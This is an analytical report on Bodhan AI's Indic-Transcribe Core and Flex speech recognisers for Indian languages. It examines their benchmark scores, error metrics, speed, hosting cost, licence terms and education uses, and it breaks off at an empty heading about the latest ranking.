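Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, argue that a single error rate hides what users most need to know. They work at Adalat AI, an Indian organisation, and focus mainly on dictation. A recogniser saves time only if correcting its transcript is quicker than typing, which depends on the kind of error. A missing comma takes a moment to fix, but writing "Section 307" for "Section 302" in a legal document is far worse, because under the old Indian Penal Code it changes murder to attempted murder.

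The SCRIBE software gives separate error rates for ordinary words, punctuation, numbers and specialist terms. All four have the same denominator, so they add up to an overall error rate. SCRIBE also allows one word to match two, because sandhi, which can join adjacent words, is common in languages such as Malayalam. Plain word error rate (WER) counts a correct merger as two errors, a substitution and a deletion.

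On recordings of Malayalam legal texts, the team's own recogniser had a plain WER of 44.5% and an overall SCRIBE rate of 30.3%. Ordinary words contributed 16.0 points of the SCRIBE rate and punctuation 12.1. These two numbers are more useful than the total for deciding what to improve. During development, the separate punctuation rate also showed that the model was adding too many marks, while its WER kept improving.

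Manohar and colleagues asked linguists to rate 80 transcripts in each of three languages for words, numbers and punctuation. They then measured how closely the ratings followed each error rate, where −1 means that more errors always went with a lower rating and 0 means no relationship. For numbers in Malayalam, the result was −0.92 for SCRIBE's number error rate and −0.03 for WER. An advantage is unsurprising here, because the number rate counts only errors in numbers, while WER counts all errors. SCRIBE's rates did about as well as WER for numbers in Hindi (−0.63 against −0.61) and for words in Kannada (−0.48 against −0.49).

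Manohar and colleagues argue that OIWER takes too much computation and can't handle the misalignments that sandhi causes. The second criticism is only partly right, because sandhi is one of the seven kinds of variation that OIWER's lists cover. A merger on the list isn't counted as an error, but one that the editors missed can still count as two. Manohar and colleagues compared the linguists' ratings only with SCRIBE and plain WER, so the ratings don't show whether SCRIBE or OIWER is better.

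OIWER counts a missing "not" as one deleted word, the same as a missing "and", even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Voice of India provides some of the best evidence of this problem. Josh Talks counted 45,008 negations, words such as "not", in eight of its languages. Microsoft's recogniser left out 6.0% of them and Sarvam Audio left out 1.0%. In one Hindi recording, the speaker says that some people can't give others even a little attention. Microsoft's transcript omits नहीं ("not"), so it means that they can.

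Some substitutions are more harmful than others, because a reader can often guess the right word from a near miss but not from an unrelated word. Josh Talks looked for substituted words that didn't resemble anything in the reference and that no other recogniser had produced. These made up 9.9% of the substitutions by ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and 6.3% of those by Saaras V3.

Several organisations now supplement the overall error rate with other measures. Sarvam AI's *Evaluating Indian Language ASR* proposes a layered method with two open-source tools, llm_wer and llm_intent_entity. Humyn Labs' *BRIDGE Report* uses OIWER as one of seven measures, on the grounds that plain WER does not account for meaning. Josh Talks plans separate tests for names, numbers and fields such as healthcare and education. Bodhan AI's documentation gives only an overall OIWER for each language, so a clinic considering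 Core would have to use its own recordings to check how accurately it transcribes doses and negations.

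## What the published scores show

Bodhan AI publishes one table of accuracy scores, covering nine recognisers and the 15 languages of Voice of India, the telephone-speech test that AI4Bharat helped make. Core has the lowest error rate in every language, although Flex ties with it in Chhattisgarhi. These are the scores for six of the systems in seven of the languages:

| System | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Malayalam | Maithili | Bhojpuri |
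|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 3.5 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Flex | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Saaras V3 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Indic Conformer | 6.5 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 16.3 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.3 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 24.6 | 21.0 | 27.2 | 24.1 |
| OmniASR LLM 7B | 9.6 | 20.9 | 40.6 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 44.6 | 26.3 |

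Saaras V3 is Sarvam AI's recogniser, Indic Conformer is AI4Bharat's earlier open model, and OmniASR LLM 7B is an open model from Meta. The scores are percentages on OIWER, an error rate that accepts listed alternative spellings.

### What 3.5 and 13.3 mean

Core makes 3.5 errors per hundred spoken words in Hindi and 13.3 in Bhojpuri.

Josh Talks reports how Saaras V3's errors divide between wrong, missing and extra words, but Bodhan AI doesn't report this for Core. If Core's errors divide the same way, its transcript of a hundred words of Hindi will have one or two wrong words, one missing and perhaps one extra. Its transcript of a hundred words of Bhojpuri will have about nine wrong words, one or two missing and three extra.

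The difference is larger for whole sentences. If errors were spread at random, about 70% of ten-word sentences in Hindi would have no errors, compared with 24% in Bhojpuri. Real errors cluster in the worst recordings, so both shares are probably higher. Someone editing a Bhojpuri transcript should still expect to correct many sentences, while a Hindi transcript may need only a quick read.

Small differences in Hindi error rates are hard to interpret. Josh Talks noted in April that the lowest Hindi error rates, then just under 5%, were close to the rate at which human transcribers disagree. Some of Core's remaining errors may therefore be mistakes in the reference transcripts or words that nobody can make out, and its 0.3-point lead over Saaras V3 is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

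Core, Flex and Saaras V3 have error rates below 20%, the rough limit for practical use, in all 15 languages. No system did this in April. Core's highest error rate is 13.6%. Indic Conformer averaged 19.0% across the languages in the April results of Bhogale and colleagues but 16.6% in Bodhan AI's table, so part of the improvement may come from changes in the scoring. Such changes should matter less for comparisons within Bodhan AI's table, where Core makes about half as many errors as Indic Conformer.

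### The printed averages don't match the scores

Bodhan AI gives an average for each system next to its 15 scores. Only Core's is the plain mean of those scores. All the others are too high:

| System | Printed average | Plain mean of the 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Saaras V3 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| Flex | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| Indic Conformer | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.1 | 18.9 |
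| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.1 | 19.8 |
| Gemma E4B | 36.1 | 30.0 |
| OmniASR LLM 7B | 44.5 | 33.0 |
| OmniASR CTC 7B | 62.5 | 54.0 |

The ranking stays the same, but Core's lead over Saaras V3 shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.4. Core makes 14% fewer errors than Saaras V3, down from 19%.

An average can legitimately differ from the plain mean if it gives some languages more weight. Josh Talks pools all the words in the test for its own ranking, so languages with more speech count for more. Such weighting doesn't explain Bodhan AI's figures. Weighting the scores by each language's hours of audio lowers Saaras V3's average to 9.5 and Core's to 8.3. Weighting by the number of clips gives 9.8 and 8.6, so Core's lead is about 1.2 points either way.

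Bodhan AI may instead have calculated an error rate for each clip and averaged those. This gives a two-word clip as much influence as a fifty-word one, and short clips are harder to transcribe. Amazon's recogniser, for example, had an error rate of 18.7% on clips under two seconds and 10.5% on clips over five seconds, according to Bhogale and colleagues. Averaging by clip would raise most averages, especially for recognisers that output words nobody said when a clip has little audio. This explanation fits the pattern, but Bodhan AI doesn't confirm it.

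The mismatch seems more like an oversight than an attempt to make Core look better. An earlier version of Bodhan AI's documentation for Flex has the same table without Core, and the other eight averages are identical. Somebody probably added Core's row later and averaged it differently.

Sankrityayan reports that the chart in Bodhan AI's release post shows a third average for Flex, 11.1, and warns against mixing the chart's numbers with those in the documentation. The plain means are safest for comparing systems because anyone can recalculate them.

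### Where Core is ahead of Saaras V3

The average also hides how uneven Core's lead is. This table has all 15 languages, starting with the one where Core is furthest ahead of Saaras V3:

| Language | Core | Saaras V3 | Flex | Saaras V3 minus Core | Flex minus Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 13.3 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Maithili | 11.3 | 14.2 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Urdu | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
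| Odia | 8.7 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Telugu | 11.4 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Kannada | 7.4 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Assamese | 8.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Bengali | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Marathi | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Malayalam | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Gujarati | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 13.6 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
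| Punjabi | 8.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Tamil | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The top five languages account for 70% of Core's total lead. In the other ten, Core is ahead by an average of 0.6 points, and in Tamil the two systems are nearly tied. Because Bodhan AI rounds to one decimal place, the true gap there could be anything from almost zero to 0.2 points.

Bodhan AI gives no margins of error, which would be most useful where Core's lead is largest. The Bhojpuri, Urdu and Odia recordings each come from about 390 people, and the Maithili recordings from 658. A recogniser that by chance suits a few dozen of those speakers could gain a noticeable fraction of a point. Chance is much less likely to explain the 2.1-point gap in Telugu, where the recordings come from 7,833 people.

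In Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, where Indic Conformer drafted the reference transcripts, Core is ahead of Saaras V3 by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 1.1 in the other 11 languages. A slight bias in the transcripts towards AI4Bharat's models could explain the larger lead, but so could better training data in those four languages.

Gemini 3 Pro may be a stronger competitor than Bodhan AI's table suggests. Its error rates in Josh Talks' August report are lower than Bodhan AI's figures in all 15 languages. In Bhojpuri, the rate is 15.3% instead of 24.1%. Its unweighted mean falls from 18.9% to 13.2%, which would put it ahead of Indic Conformer and reduce Core's lead over it from 10.2 points to 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro also narrowly beats Core in Chhattisgarhi, with 13.4%. The two organisations' figures for Saaras V3 agree in every language. Their figures for Gemini 3 Flash agree to within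 0.1 points in 13 languages, but Bodhan AI's are 7.1 points higher in Malayalam and 5.4 higher in Punjabi. Perhaps they used different instructions or different versions of Gemini 3 Pro, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy.

### What Flex's flexibility costs

On average, Flex makes 1.7 more errors per hundred words than Core, or about 20% more. In 11 of the 15 languages, the increase is between 12% and 20%. That amounts to only 0.6 more errors per hundred words in Hindi and Urdu, where Core makes few errors, and about two more in Malayalam.

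The increase in errors is much larger in Kannada (31%), Maithili (34%) and Bhojpuri (39%). Flex gets almost one word in five wrong in Bhojpuri. It may do worse in Bhojpuri and Maithili because it also has to learn Chhattisgarhi and Haryanvi, close relatives that it could confuse with them. That wouldn't explain the increase in Kannada, which belongs to a different language family. Bodhan AI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the extra languages from that of the extra scripts.

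Flex's trouble identifying languages is unlikely to have caused the gap. If the language weren't specified, Flex would probably write many of the Urdu recordings in Devanagari, and nearly every word of such a transcript counts as wrong. Josh Talks found that ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 wrote 7% of Urdu clips in Devanagari, and that those clips contained half of its Urdu errors. Flex could not have scored 5.6% in Urdu if it had had to identify the language, so the testers almost certainly specified it. Results will probably be worse in services that rely on Flex to identify the language.

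Bodhan AI also doesn't specify which of Flex's three modes it tested. Native script is the most likely, because Bodhan AI recommends it and it is the easiest to compare with Core. Mixed script might score nearly as well, since the lists of accepted forms include many English spellings and digits. Without a score for each mode, readers can't tell whether asking for digits or Latin letters adds errors.

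For a company that needs digits in its Hindi transcripts, a loss of 0.6 points is small. It could instead run Core and convert the numbers with other software, but that software will make some mistakes too. For Bhojpuri, Core with separate software is probably better, because the converter would have to add more than five errors per hundred words to cancel out Core's advantage.

Flex is roughly level with Saaras V3. It makes fewer errors in Bengali, Chhattisgarhi, Odia, Telugu and Urdu and more in the other ten languages.

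### Core's score in a language it doesn't list

Core and Flex both have an error rate of 13.6% in Chhattisgarhi, a language Core doesn't officially support. In every other language, Flex's error rate is at least 0.6 points higher than Core's, so the match looks suspicious.

A copying mistake could explain why Core's Chhattisgarhi score matches Flex's, but a more ordinary explanation is that Core has a real score despite not supporting the language, and the match is a coincidence. Bhogale and colleagues say that when a recogniser has no setting for a dialect such as Chhattisgarhi, they instruct it through a prompt or use its Hindi setting. This follows India's 2011 census, which classes Chhattisgarhi under Hindi. Josh Talks gives Core the same 13.6%, which makes a mistake in Bodhan AI's documentation alone less likely.

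The 13.6% score is rather impressive if it is real. Chhattisgarhi has its own grammatical forms, such as मा for Hindi में ("in"), and the reference transcripts keep them. A recogniser that turned everything into standard Hindi would probably score much worse. Core may have learned Chhattisgarhi forms from training audio labelled as Hindi.

An earlier copy of the Core documentation, from Bodhan AI's model page under another Hugging Face account, omits Chhattisgarhi. It gives an average of 8.53% for the other 14 languages, based on 283,668 clips, about 11,000 fewer than the full test has in those languages. There is no explanation for the missing clips.

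The released documentation has an average of 8.34% for the same 14 languages, slightly better than in the earlier version. No language's score got worse, and Maithili and Malayalam improved the most, by about half a point each. Either Bodhan AI continued to train the model or the scoring changed. But the headline average rose to 8.7% because it now includes Chhattisgarhi, Core's worst language. Including it also narrows Core's lead over Saaras V3 from 1.5 points to 1.4.

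### Twelve languages without a score

Bodhan AI has not published error rates for 12 of Flex's 27 languages:

- nine scheduled languages: Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Manipuri, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi
- Indian-accented English
- Bhili and Haryanvi

The first 11 of these are also in Core, so fewer than half of the missing scheduled languages could be called minor omissions for a national education project. Nepali, Santali and Sindhi each have millions of speakers.

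In its documentation for Flex, Bodhan AI tells users to check the score for each language before relying on it. Bhili, the only language it singles out as weak, has no published score.

Bodhan AI warned in the earlier Core documentation of high error rates in Kashmiri, Maithili, Sanskrit, Bodo and Bhili, which suggests that it had measured all five. Of these, only Maithili has a published score. Its error rate in that version was 11.8%, lower than the rates for Malayalam and Bhojpuri, which were not in the warning. The warning must therefore rest on another test or on a loose judgement, and a user can't tell from it whether to expect an error rate of 15% or 50% in Kashmiri.

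The 15 published scores are a poor basis for guessing the model's error rates in its other languages. Related languages can have very different error rates, as Hindi and Bhojpuri do. Santali, Bodo and Manipuri belong to language families that the test doesn't cover. Sanskrit has few everyday speakers, so choosing suitable test recordings would be difficult.

The gap for Haryanvi is the easiest to narrow. Voice of India's Hindi recordings include people from Haryanvi-speaking districts. Separate scores for them would show how well Flex transcribes Hindi spoken with that accent, though they would not replace a test of Haryanvi itself.

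### The evidence on accents

Bodhan AI says both models handle "the full diversity of Indian accents". The best evidence for this is indirect. Voice of India has Hindi speakers from 306 districts, and Core could hardly average a 3.5% error rate if it failed with many of their accents. The Telugu and Bengali results, which also cover thousands of speakers, are weaker evidence of the same kind.

A system with a low average error rate can still do much worse in some districts. Scribe v2 has an overall error rate of 5.9% in Hindi, but Josh Talks found rates from 2.4% to 12.1% across 238 districts. Saaras V3, whose overall rate of 3.8% is close to Core's, had rates of 2.3% in Gurgaon and 5.7% in Sonipat, two districts near Delhi. The two district figures are rough because they come from only 41 and 133 clips. Josh Talks has published maps comparing 22 systems by district, but Bodhan AI gives no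 district scores for Core or Flex in its documentation.

It also doesn't give scores by sex, age or sound quality, all of which affected other systems. Josh Talks found that recognisers made roughly 20% more errors on men's speech than on women's. Bhogale and colleagues found higher error rates for speakers aged 18 to 22 than for those over 45. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13.4% on the clearest quarter of the recordings to 23.4% on the least clear quarter. Comparing Core's scores by sound quality would test Bodhan AI's claim that the model holds up in crowded markets and call centres.

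The evidence is weakest for English. Bodhan AI reports a test on speakers from 19 states but gives neither its name nor its result. Bhogale and colleagues list Svarah, a suitable test of Indian-accented English that Khapra helped create. According to Shivam, Sarvam's co-founder published a chart of Svarah results on which Saaras V3 had a lower error rate than the other systems he compared it with. Bodhan AI could publish Svarah error rates for Core and Flex too.

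### No outside test so far

As of early December 2026, no organisation unconnected with the developers appears to have published a test of Core or Flex. Josh Talks, AI4Bharat's partner on Voice of India, has published scores for Core, but they match Bodhan AI's to the decimal in all 15 languages, so they are probably the same measurements.

*Vimarsha* (2026), a test released in September, has about 100 hours of speech in all 22 scheduled languages and, like Voice of India, accepts alternative spellings. It covers systems including Indic Conformer and two of Sarvam's models, but not Core or Flex. Testing Core and Flex on it would be the obvious next step, since it could provide the first public scores for the nine scheduled languages that Bodhan AI leaves out.

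It would also test the claim about noise, because it separates 43 hours of fairly clean recordings from 56 hours of speech in everyday surroundings. On average, the speech is about 7,400 times as powerful as the background noise in the clean part, but only 12 times as powerful in the other. Some languages have very little audio, such as Dogri with 0.8 hours, so their scores would be a first indication at best.

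## Speed, price, licence and use

Users can download Indic-Transcribe's weights for free and run them on their own computer, or pay Bodhan AI to run the model for them. Each model takes up 4.6 GB, which fits on many ordinary graphics cards. In its instructions for Core, Bodhan AI lists five standard Python packages to install. The software reads WAV, FLAC and MP3 files and converts the sample rate itself. The download also contains code that runs on the user's machine, so a school's IT staff should check that code before installing it on a server that holds pupils' data.

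Sankrityayan reports that the hosted service costs ₹0.10 per minute of audio, or ₹6 an hour. This is a fifth of the ₹30 an hour listed in Sarvam AI's *API Pricing*. New accounts come with ₹10 of credit, enough for 100 minutes. Requests follow the same format as OpenAI's, so developers whose apps already use that format can reuse much of their code.

### Cutting up an hour-long lesson

Because the hosted service accepts at most 30 seconds of audio per request, an hour-long lesson needs at least 120 requests. There are three obvious ways to cut it:

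| Method | Requests | Audio sent | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds | 120 | 60 min | ₹6.00 | Split words |
| Every 29 seconds, with a one-second overlap | 125 | 62 min 4 s | ₹6.21 | Repeated or missing words where the clips join |
| At pauses, about every 20 seconds | 180 | 60 min | ₹6.00 | Missed pauses in a noisy room |

These costs assume that Bodhan AI charges for the exact length of each clip. If it rounded every request up to a full minute, the first method would cost ₹12 and the third ₹18. Sankrityayan doesn't mention rounding, so it is worth checking the bill for a few clips before uploading a year of lessons.

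Cutting the audio in the middle of the word "upload" leaves half of it in each clip, and the decoder may turn the halves into two other words or drop them. Cuts between words can also cause errors. If a teacher says "seven eight hundred", meaning 700 to 800, and the cut falls after "seven", the first clip's transcript ends with a stray 7 and the next begins with 800.

Overlapping the clips keeps most words from being cut off, but the software that joins the text must detect the repeated part. If the model transcribes "files" as फाइल्स at the end of one clip and फाइलें at the start of the next, the software may keep both.

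Cutting at pauses usually works better for a lesson, as long as the pieces aren't too short. Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report* on ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 found the most errors in the shortest segments, which give a recogniser the least context. Core probably has the same weakness, since its decoder also relies on context. A sensible program would let each clip run to nearly 30 seconds, then cut at the last pause.

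### How fast Core is

Bodhan AI gave speeds for Core on a single H100, a powerful NVIDIA data-centre chip, in an earlier version of the model's documentation. The released documentation omits these figures, so they may not exactly match the released model.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Test audio | 3,000 clips, 3.11 hours in total |
| Speed when processing clips in batches | 911 times real time |
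| Clips per second in batches | 244 |
| Median time for one clip on its own | 286 milliseconds |
| Time within which 90% of single clips finished | 398 milliseconds |

The two batch speeds are consistent. Transcribing 3.11 hours of audio at 911 times real time takes 12.3 seconds, as does transcribing 3,000 clips at 244 per second. At this rate, Core would transcribe an hour-long lesson in about four seconds.

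Core is much slower when it processes one clip at a time. It takes 286 milliseconds per clip, and the test clips averaged 3.7 seconds, so it runs at about 13 times real-time speed. At that rate, all 3,000 clips would take roughly 14 minutes.

Transcribing clips in batches is faster because the chip can use each read of the decoder's parameters for many clips at once. To write a token, it has to read all 419 million parameters, about 0.8 GB at 16 bits each. That read produces one token for a single clip but 100 tokens for a batch of 100 clips.

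An hour-long lesson is easy to process in a batch because all 120 of its 30-second clips exist before the work starts. However, a single clip will take longer than 286 milliseconds because it has about eight times as many words as the average test clip.

The hosted service would charge ₹60,000 to transcribe an archive of 10,000 hours of recorded lessons. One H100 running the downloaded model in batches would take about 11 hours, so an organisation with the staff to set it up could well save money by renting an H100 for a day. Someone with a few lessons a week would gain little from renting one. Bodhan AI gives no speeds for the cheaper chips that most schools and small companies have.

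### Why Core can't caption a live lesson

Live captions have to appear while the teacher is still talking. The audio arrives in real time, so a model that can transcribe 911 times faster than real time is idle for most of the lesson. The delay between a word and its caption is what matters to the viewer.

Core's encoder uses later sounds as well as earlier ones, so it needs the whole clip before it starts. With 30-second clips, the first word would appear more than 30 seconds after it was spoken. Three-second clips would reduce the delay to just over three seconds, but they would require ten times as many cuts and give the decoder much less context.

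NVIDIA describes a streaming Nemotron recogniser that processes only the newest audio and keeps the encoder's earlier results in memory, so it can transcribe speech without waiting for the audio to end or reprocessing earlier audio.

Bodhan AI planned a streaming model of its own, Indic-Transcribe-lite. In an earlier version of Flex's documentation, the company listed it with the same 27 languages and a delay of 35 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 150 for Flex. It would write only in native script and could not identify the language. Flex's 150 milliseconds is hard to reconcile with Core's 286, because the two models are the same size. Perhaps the Flex test used shorter clips.

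The streaming model does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In the released documentation for Flex, Bodhan AI still directs people who need live transcription to "Indic-Transcribe-lite", but the only speech recognisers in the September collection from Bodhan AI (2026) are Core and Flex. Other Indian developers already offer live transcription. Saaras V3 has a separate live interface, according to its AWS listing, and ARTPARK-IISc's *SraVaani-0.5-live* is a streaming model for 63 Indian languages and dialects.

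A voice tutor can work without streaming. When a pupil pauses after a short question, the app sends the clip, and the text could come back within half a second on a fast connection. Captions and phone conversations, in which people interrupt each other, need a true streaming model.

### One speaker, close to the microphone

Both models are designed for one speaker at a time, so if a teacher asks a question and three pupils answer in turn, the transcript will not show who said what. Bodhan AI recommends adding a diarization program, which identifies who spoke when, and transcribing each turn separately. NVIDIA's *what is the best open source streaming speech recognition model for transcribing* describes one such program, Streaming Sortformer, which connects directly to NVIDIA's Nemotron recognisers, but developers would have to connect it to Core themselves.

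Diarization creates new difficulties in a classroom. It turns a pupil's "yes, sir" into a clip of less than a second, with almost no context. When two pupils talk at once, labelling the speakers doesn't separate their voices. Separating them takes another kind of software, which Sankrityayan lists among Bodhan AI's future plans.

Distance from the microphone is probably a bigger problem than it seems, because the power of sound falls with the square of the distance. If a phone is 20 centimetres from the teacher and 4 metres from a pupil who speaks equally loudly, the pupil's voice reaches it directly with about 1/400 of the power. The ceiling fan is just as loud while the pupil speaks, and echoes from the walls blur the pupil's words. Bodhan AI kept its warning about such recordings in the released documentation for Flex but dropped it from Core's, although it has published no evidence that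 Core has overcome these problems.

A cheap clip-on microphone for the teacher will probably improve the transcript of a recorded lesson more than choosing Core over Flex, though it won't pick up the pupils well.

### What the licence allows

Both models come with the Indic Open Model License 1.0. Bodhan AI provides a plain-language summary, but the full text prevails if the two differ. Anyone may use, modify and share the models for free, including commercially, under five conditions.

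Anyone who shares a model must credit it with the words "Built with [Model Name] from Bodhan AI / AI4Bharat". If they share a modified version, or run one as a service for others, they must keep it under the same licence. For example, a state that adapted Core to a local dialect and gave it to its schools could not forbid those schools from sharing it.

Companies need written permission from Bodhan AI to offer a model as a hosted service that others call directly, unless they publicly release an equally capable open version within 90 days. Non-profits, governments and academic users don't need permission.

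It could be hard to tell a product from a hosted service. A company may run Core inside its own tutoring app, but it has to ask permission to sell speech recognition to other app makers. A website where journalists upload interviews and receive transcripts is somewhere in between, so its owner would be wise to ask too.

The licence also bans several uses for everyone:

- sexual material involving children
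- weapons development
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- disinformation campaigns
- automated decisions about people's legal rights without human oversight
- deepfakes and voice clones made without consent
- robocalls and phone scams
- AI companions that simulate romance or encourage emotional dependency

Some of these have little to do with transcription, perhaps because Bodhan AI wrote the list with its text-to-speech model in mind as well. Surveillance is the most relevant to a speech recogniser. At Core's batch speed, one H100 could in principle transcribe about 900 phone lines in real time.

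The last condition requires a company to get a separate commercial licence if its product has at least 500 million monthly users or $250 million in annual revenue. Very few products are that large. Krutrim, another Indian AI developer, has a community licence with a much lower threshold, which treats use as commercial only above 1 million monthly users. Bodhan AI's summary refers to the product's size, so a large bank with a small voice app seems exempt, but its lawyers would need to check the full text.

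Users also have to follow the separate licence for NVIDIA's Canary, and they are responsible for complying with data-protection law. Bodhan AI gives no warranty. It advertises Core's healthcare vocabulary but has not tested or certified the model for medical use, so a clinic would have to test it itself.

### "Open" and "digital public good"

The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for calling software open source. Its ten criteria include bans on discriminating against people or groups and on restricting fields of use. Three of the five conditions in Bodhan AI's licence conflict with it:

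| Condition | Compatible with the Open Source Definition? |
|---|---|
| Give credit | Yes |
| Keep modified versions under the same licence | Yes, as in the GNU General Public License |
| Ask before hosting for others | No, it restricts a kind of business and exempts some groups |
| Avoid the banned uses | No, it restricts fields of use |
| Get a commercial licence above a certain size | No, it treats large companies differently |

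One conflict would be enough to rule the models out. "Open-weight" is the accurate term.

The launch reports in Business Standard and The Week also call the models "digital public goods". The UN-supported Digital Public Goods Alliance has a formal standard for this term with nine requirements. One is an approved open licence, which for software means a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The Indic Open Model License does not qualify, for the reasons in the table.

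The models might meet other parts of the standard, such as relevance to the UN's development goals, which include education. Khapra and the launch reports seem to use "digital public good" more loosely, to mean shared technology that serves the public. That describes the aim fairly, but a government department whose rules require a certified digital public good can't rely on it.

### Are the restrictions justified?

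The best argument for the conditions is that they stop large companies from taking shared work without giving anything back. *Draft of Open Data License for Consultation* makes this case for datasets. SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights organisation, drafted the licence with Viswam.ai and Swecha, whose volunteers have built Telugu speech datasets. The licence would require users of such data to contribute to the community and not make the data proprietary.

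Bodhan AI's hosting rule applies a similar idea to models. Without it, a large cloud company could offer Core for less than Bodhan AI does and take customers whose payments might help fund the next version. The 90-day exception fits this reasoning, because a company that releases an equally good open model has given something back.

The opposing argument is that the public has already paid. *Advancing Open-Source AI in India* (2026), a policy brief for Germany's development ministry (BMZ), credits open-source AI with lowering barriers for startups, researchers and public institutions. Sarvam AI faced this argument over a language model that the government had subsidised with ₹98.68 crore (₹986.8 million). Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports that the entrepreneur Paras Chopra asked why a taxpayer-subsidised model should stay closed when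 privately funded startups released theirs. Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar replied that the government was receiving equity in return, but the company decided to release its models under permissive licences.

Bodhan AI could have done the same. AboutCode's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0* lists a ready-made permissive licence that covers a model's parameters, data, documentation and software. AI4Bharat already lets competitors use its IndicVoices recordings commercially.

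The choice makes little practical difference to schools, state governments and most startups, because they can use Indic-Transcribe freely either way. The hosting rule mainly affects cloud companies, but it also hurts small users who can't run Core themselves. With fewer companies offering it as a service, they depend more on Bodhan AI's prices and reliability.

The banned uses are harder to enforce than the hosting rule, because a company that sells access to Core has to advertise, while someone can transcribe intercepted calls on a private server without telling anyone. Asking for contact details before the download may discourage some misuse, but Bodhan AI can't recall existing copies.

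### The tutor and the teacher's assistant

Bodhan AI launched two education products along with the models. One of them, Student Tutor Bot, is for pupils in Classes 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. They can type or speak questions in 22 Indian languages, and the bot answers using their textbooks, which follow the national or state curriculum. The Week reports that the bot guides pupils through problems step by step, with a digital canvas for diagrams and calculations, and uses their answers to decide what to teach next.

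This should suit Indic-Transcribe fairly well, because one pupil speaks briefly into a nearby phone and the app can get the language from the pupil's settings. If the 22 languages are the scheduled ones, though, nine of them have no published error rate. A small mistake can also change a maths question, for example by turning "three" into "thirty", so the app should show pupils the transcript before it answers.

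Teacher Assistant Bot produces lesson plans, worksheets, quizzes and homework for a given grade, subject and difficulty. Teachers can also upload pupils' work and have the bot assess it against their own marking criteria. Vishnukumar reports that teachers can edit, regenerate or discard anything it produces. The bot probably uses speech recognition less than Indic-OCR, which can read handwritten answers. Sankrityayan suggests that developers could use Indic-Transcribe to turn a teacher's recorded explanation into searchable notes, but this is not a feature of the bot.

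The education apps will stay free for learners, teachers and partner states, according to Free Press Journal. Someone else will have to pay for the computing. At the hosted price, speech recognition would cost ₹100 a year for a pupil who spoke to the tutor for five minutes on each of 200 school days, or ₹100 million for a million such pupils. Bodhan AI's own costs are presumably lower than the price it charges, but generating the tutor's answers also costs money.

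### Privacy plans and use so far

Bodhan AI promised to anonymise data, follow national rules on education data and host the service in India, but these were still plans at the launch. The launch reports don't say how long Bodhan AI will keep recordings, who can listen to them or whether it will train future models on them.

Speech is harder to anonymise than exam results. Even if a pupil's name is deleted from the file, classmates or software may recognise the voice, and the pupil may mention a parent's job or an illness. The safest option is to delete the audio once it has been transcribed, but the developers would then lose recordings that could help them fix the model's errors on children's speech.

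India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires a parent's consent, with some exceptions, to process the data of anyone under 18. A school that downloads Core avoids sending recordings to Bodhan AI, but it takes on the legal duties itself.

There is little public evidence of how widely people use the models. Hugging Face counted 58 downloads of Core and 95 of Flex in the first days after the release, and Flex's page later showed 448 for the previous month. These counts don't include people who use the hosted service, and one downloaded copy can serve a whole state. As of early December, no news report appears to name a state or school that regularly uses either bot.

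## How it compares with other speech systems for Indian languages

Core has the lowest published error rates on Voice of India, but it can't transcribe live speech. Neither Core nor Flex covers more than a few languages outside India's 22 scheduled languages. The main alternatives are SraVaani 1.0, an open model from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, and several commercial services. A dash in this table marks an unconfirmed detail.

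| System | Languages | Evidence of accuracy | Live transcription | Access | Price per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 25 | Voice of India, 15 languages | No | Open weights or hosted | Free to run, ₹6 hosted |
| Flex | 27 | Voice of India, 15 languages | No | Open weights or hosted | Free to run, ₹6 hosted |
| SraVaani 1.0 | 65 | Developers' own test, 49 languages | In a separate model | Open weights | Free to run |
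| Saaras V3 | 23 | Voice of India, 15 languages, and developer's own tests | Yes | Hosted | ₹30 |
| Sarvam Audio | 22 | Voice of India, 15 languages, and developer's own test | Quick results for short clips | Hosted | ₹30, or ₹45 with speaker labels |
| Prisma v2.5 | 10 | Developer's own test, 9 languages | Yes | Hosted | – |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 5 Indian | General leaderboard for live speech | Yes | Hosted | – |
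| Chariot-1-ASR Realtime | 10 | Developer's own test, 10 languages | Yes | – | – |

### The latest Voice of India ranking

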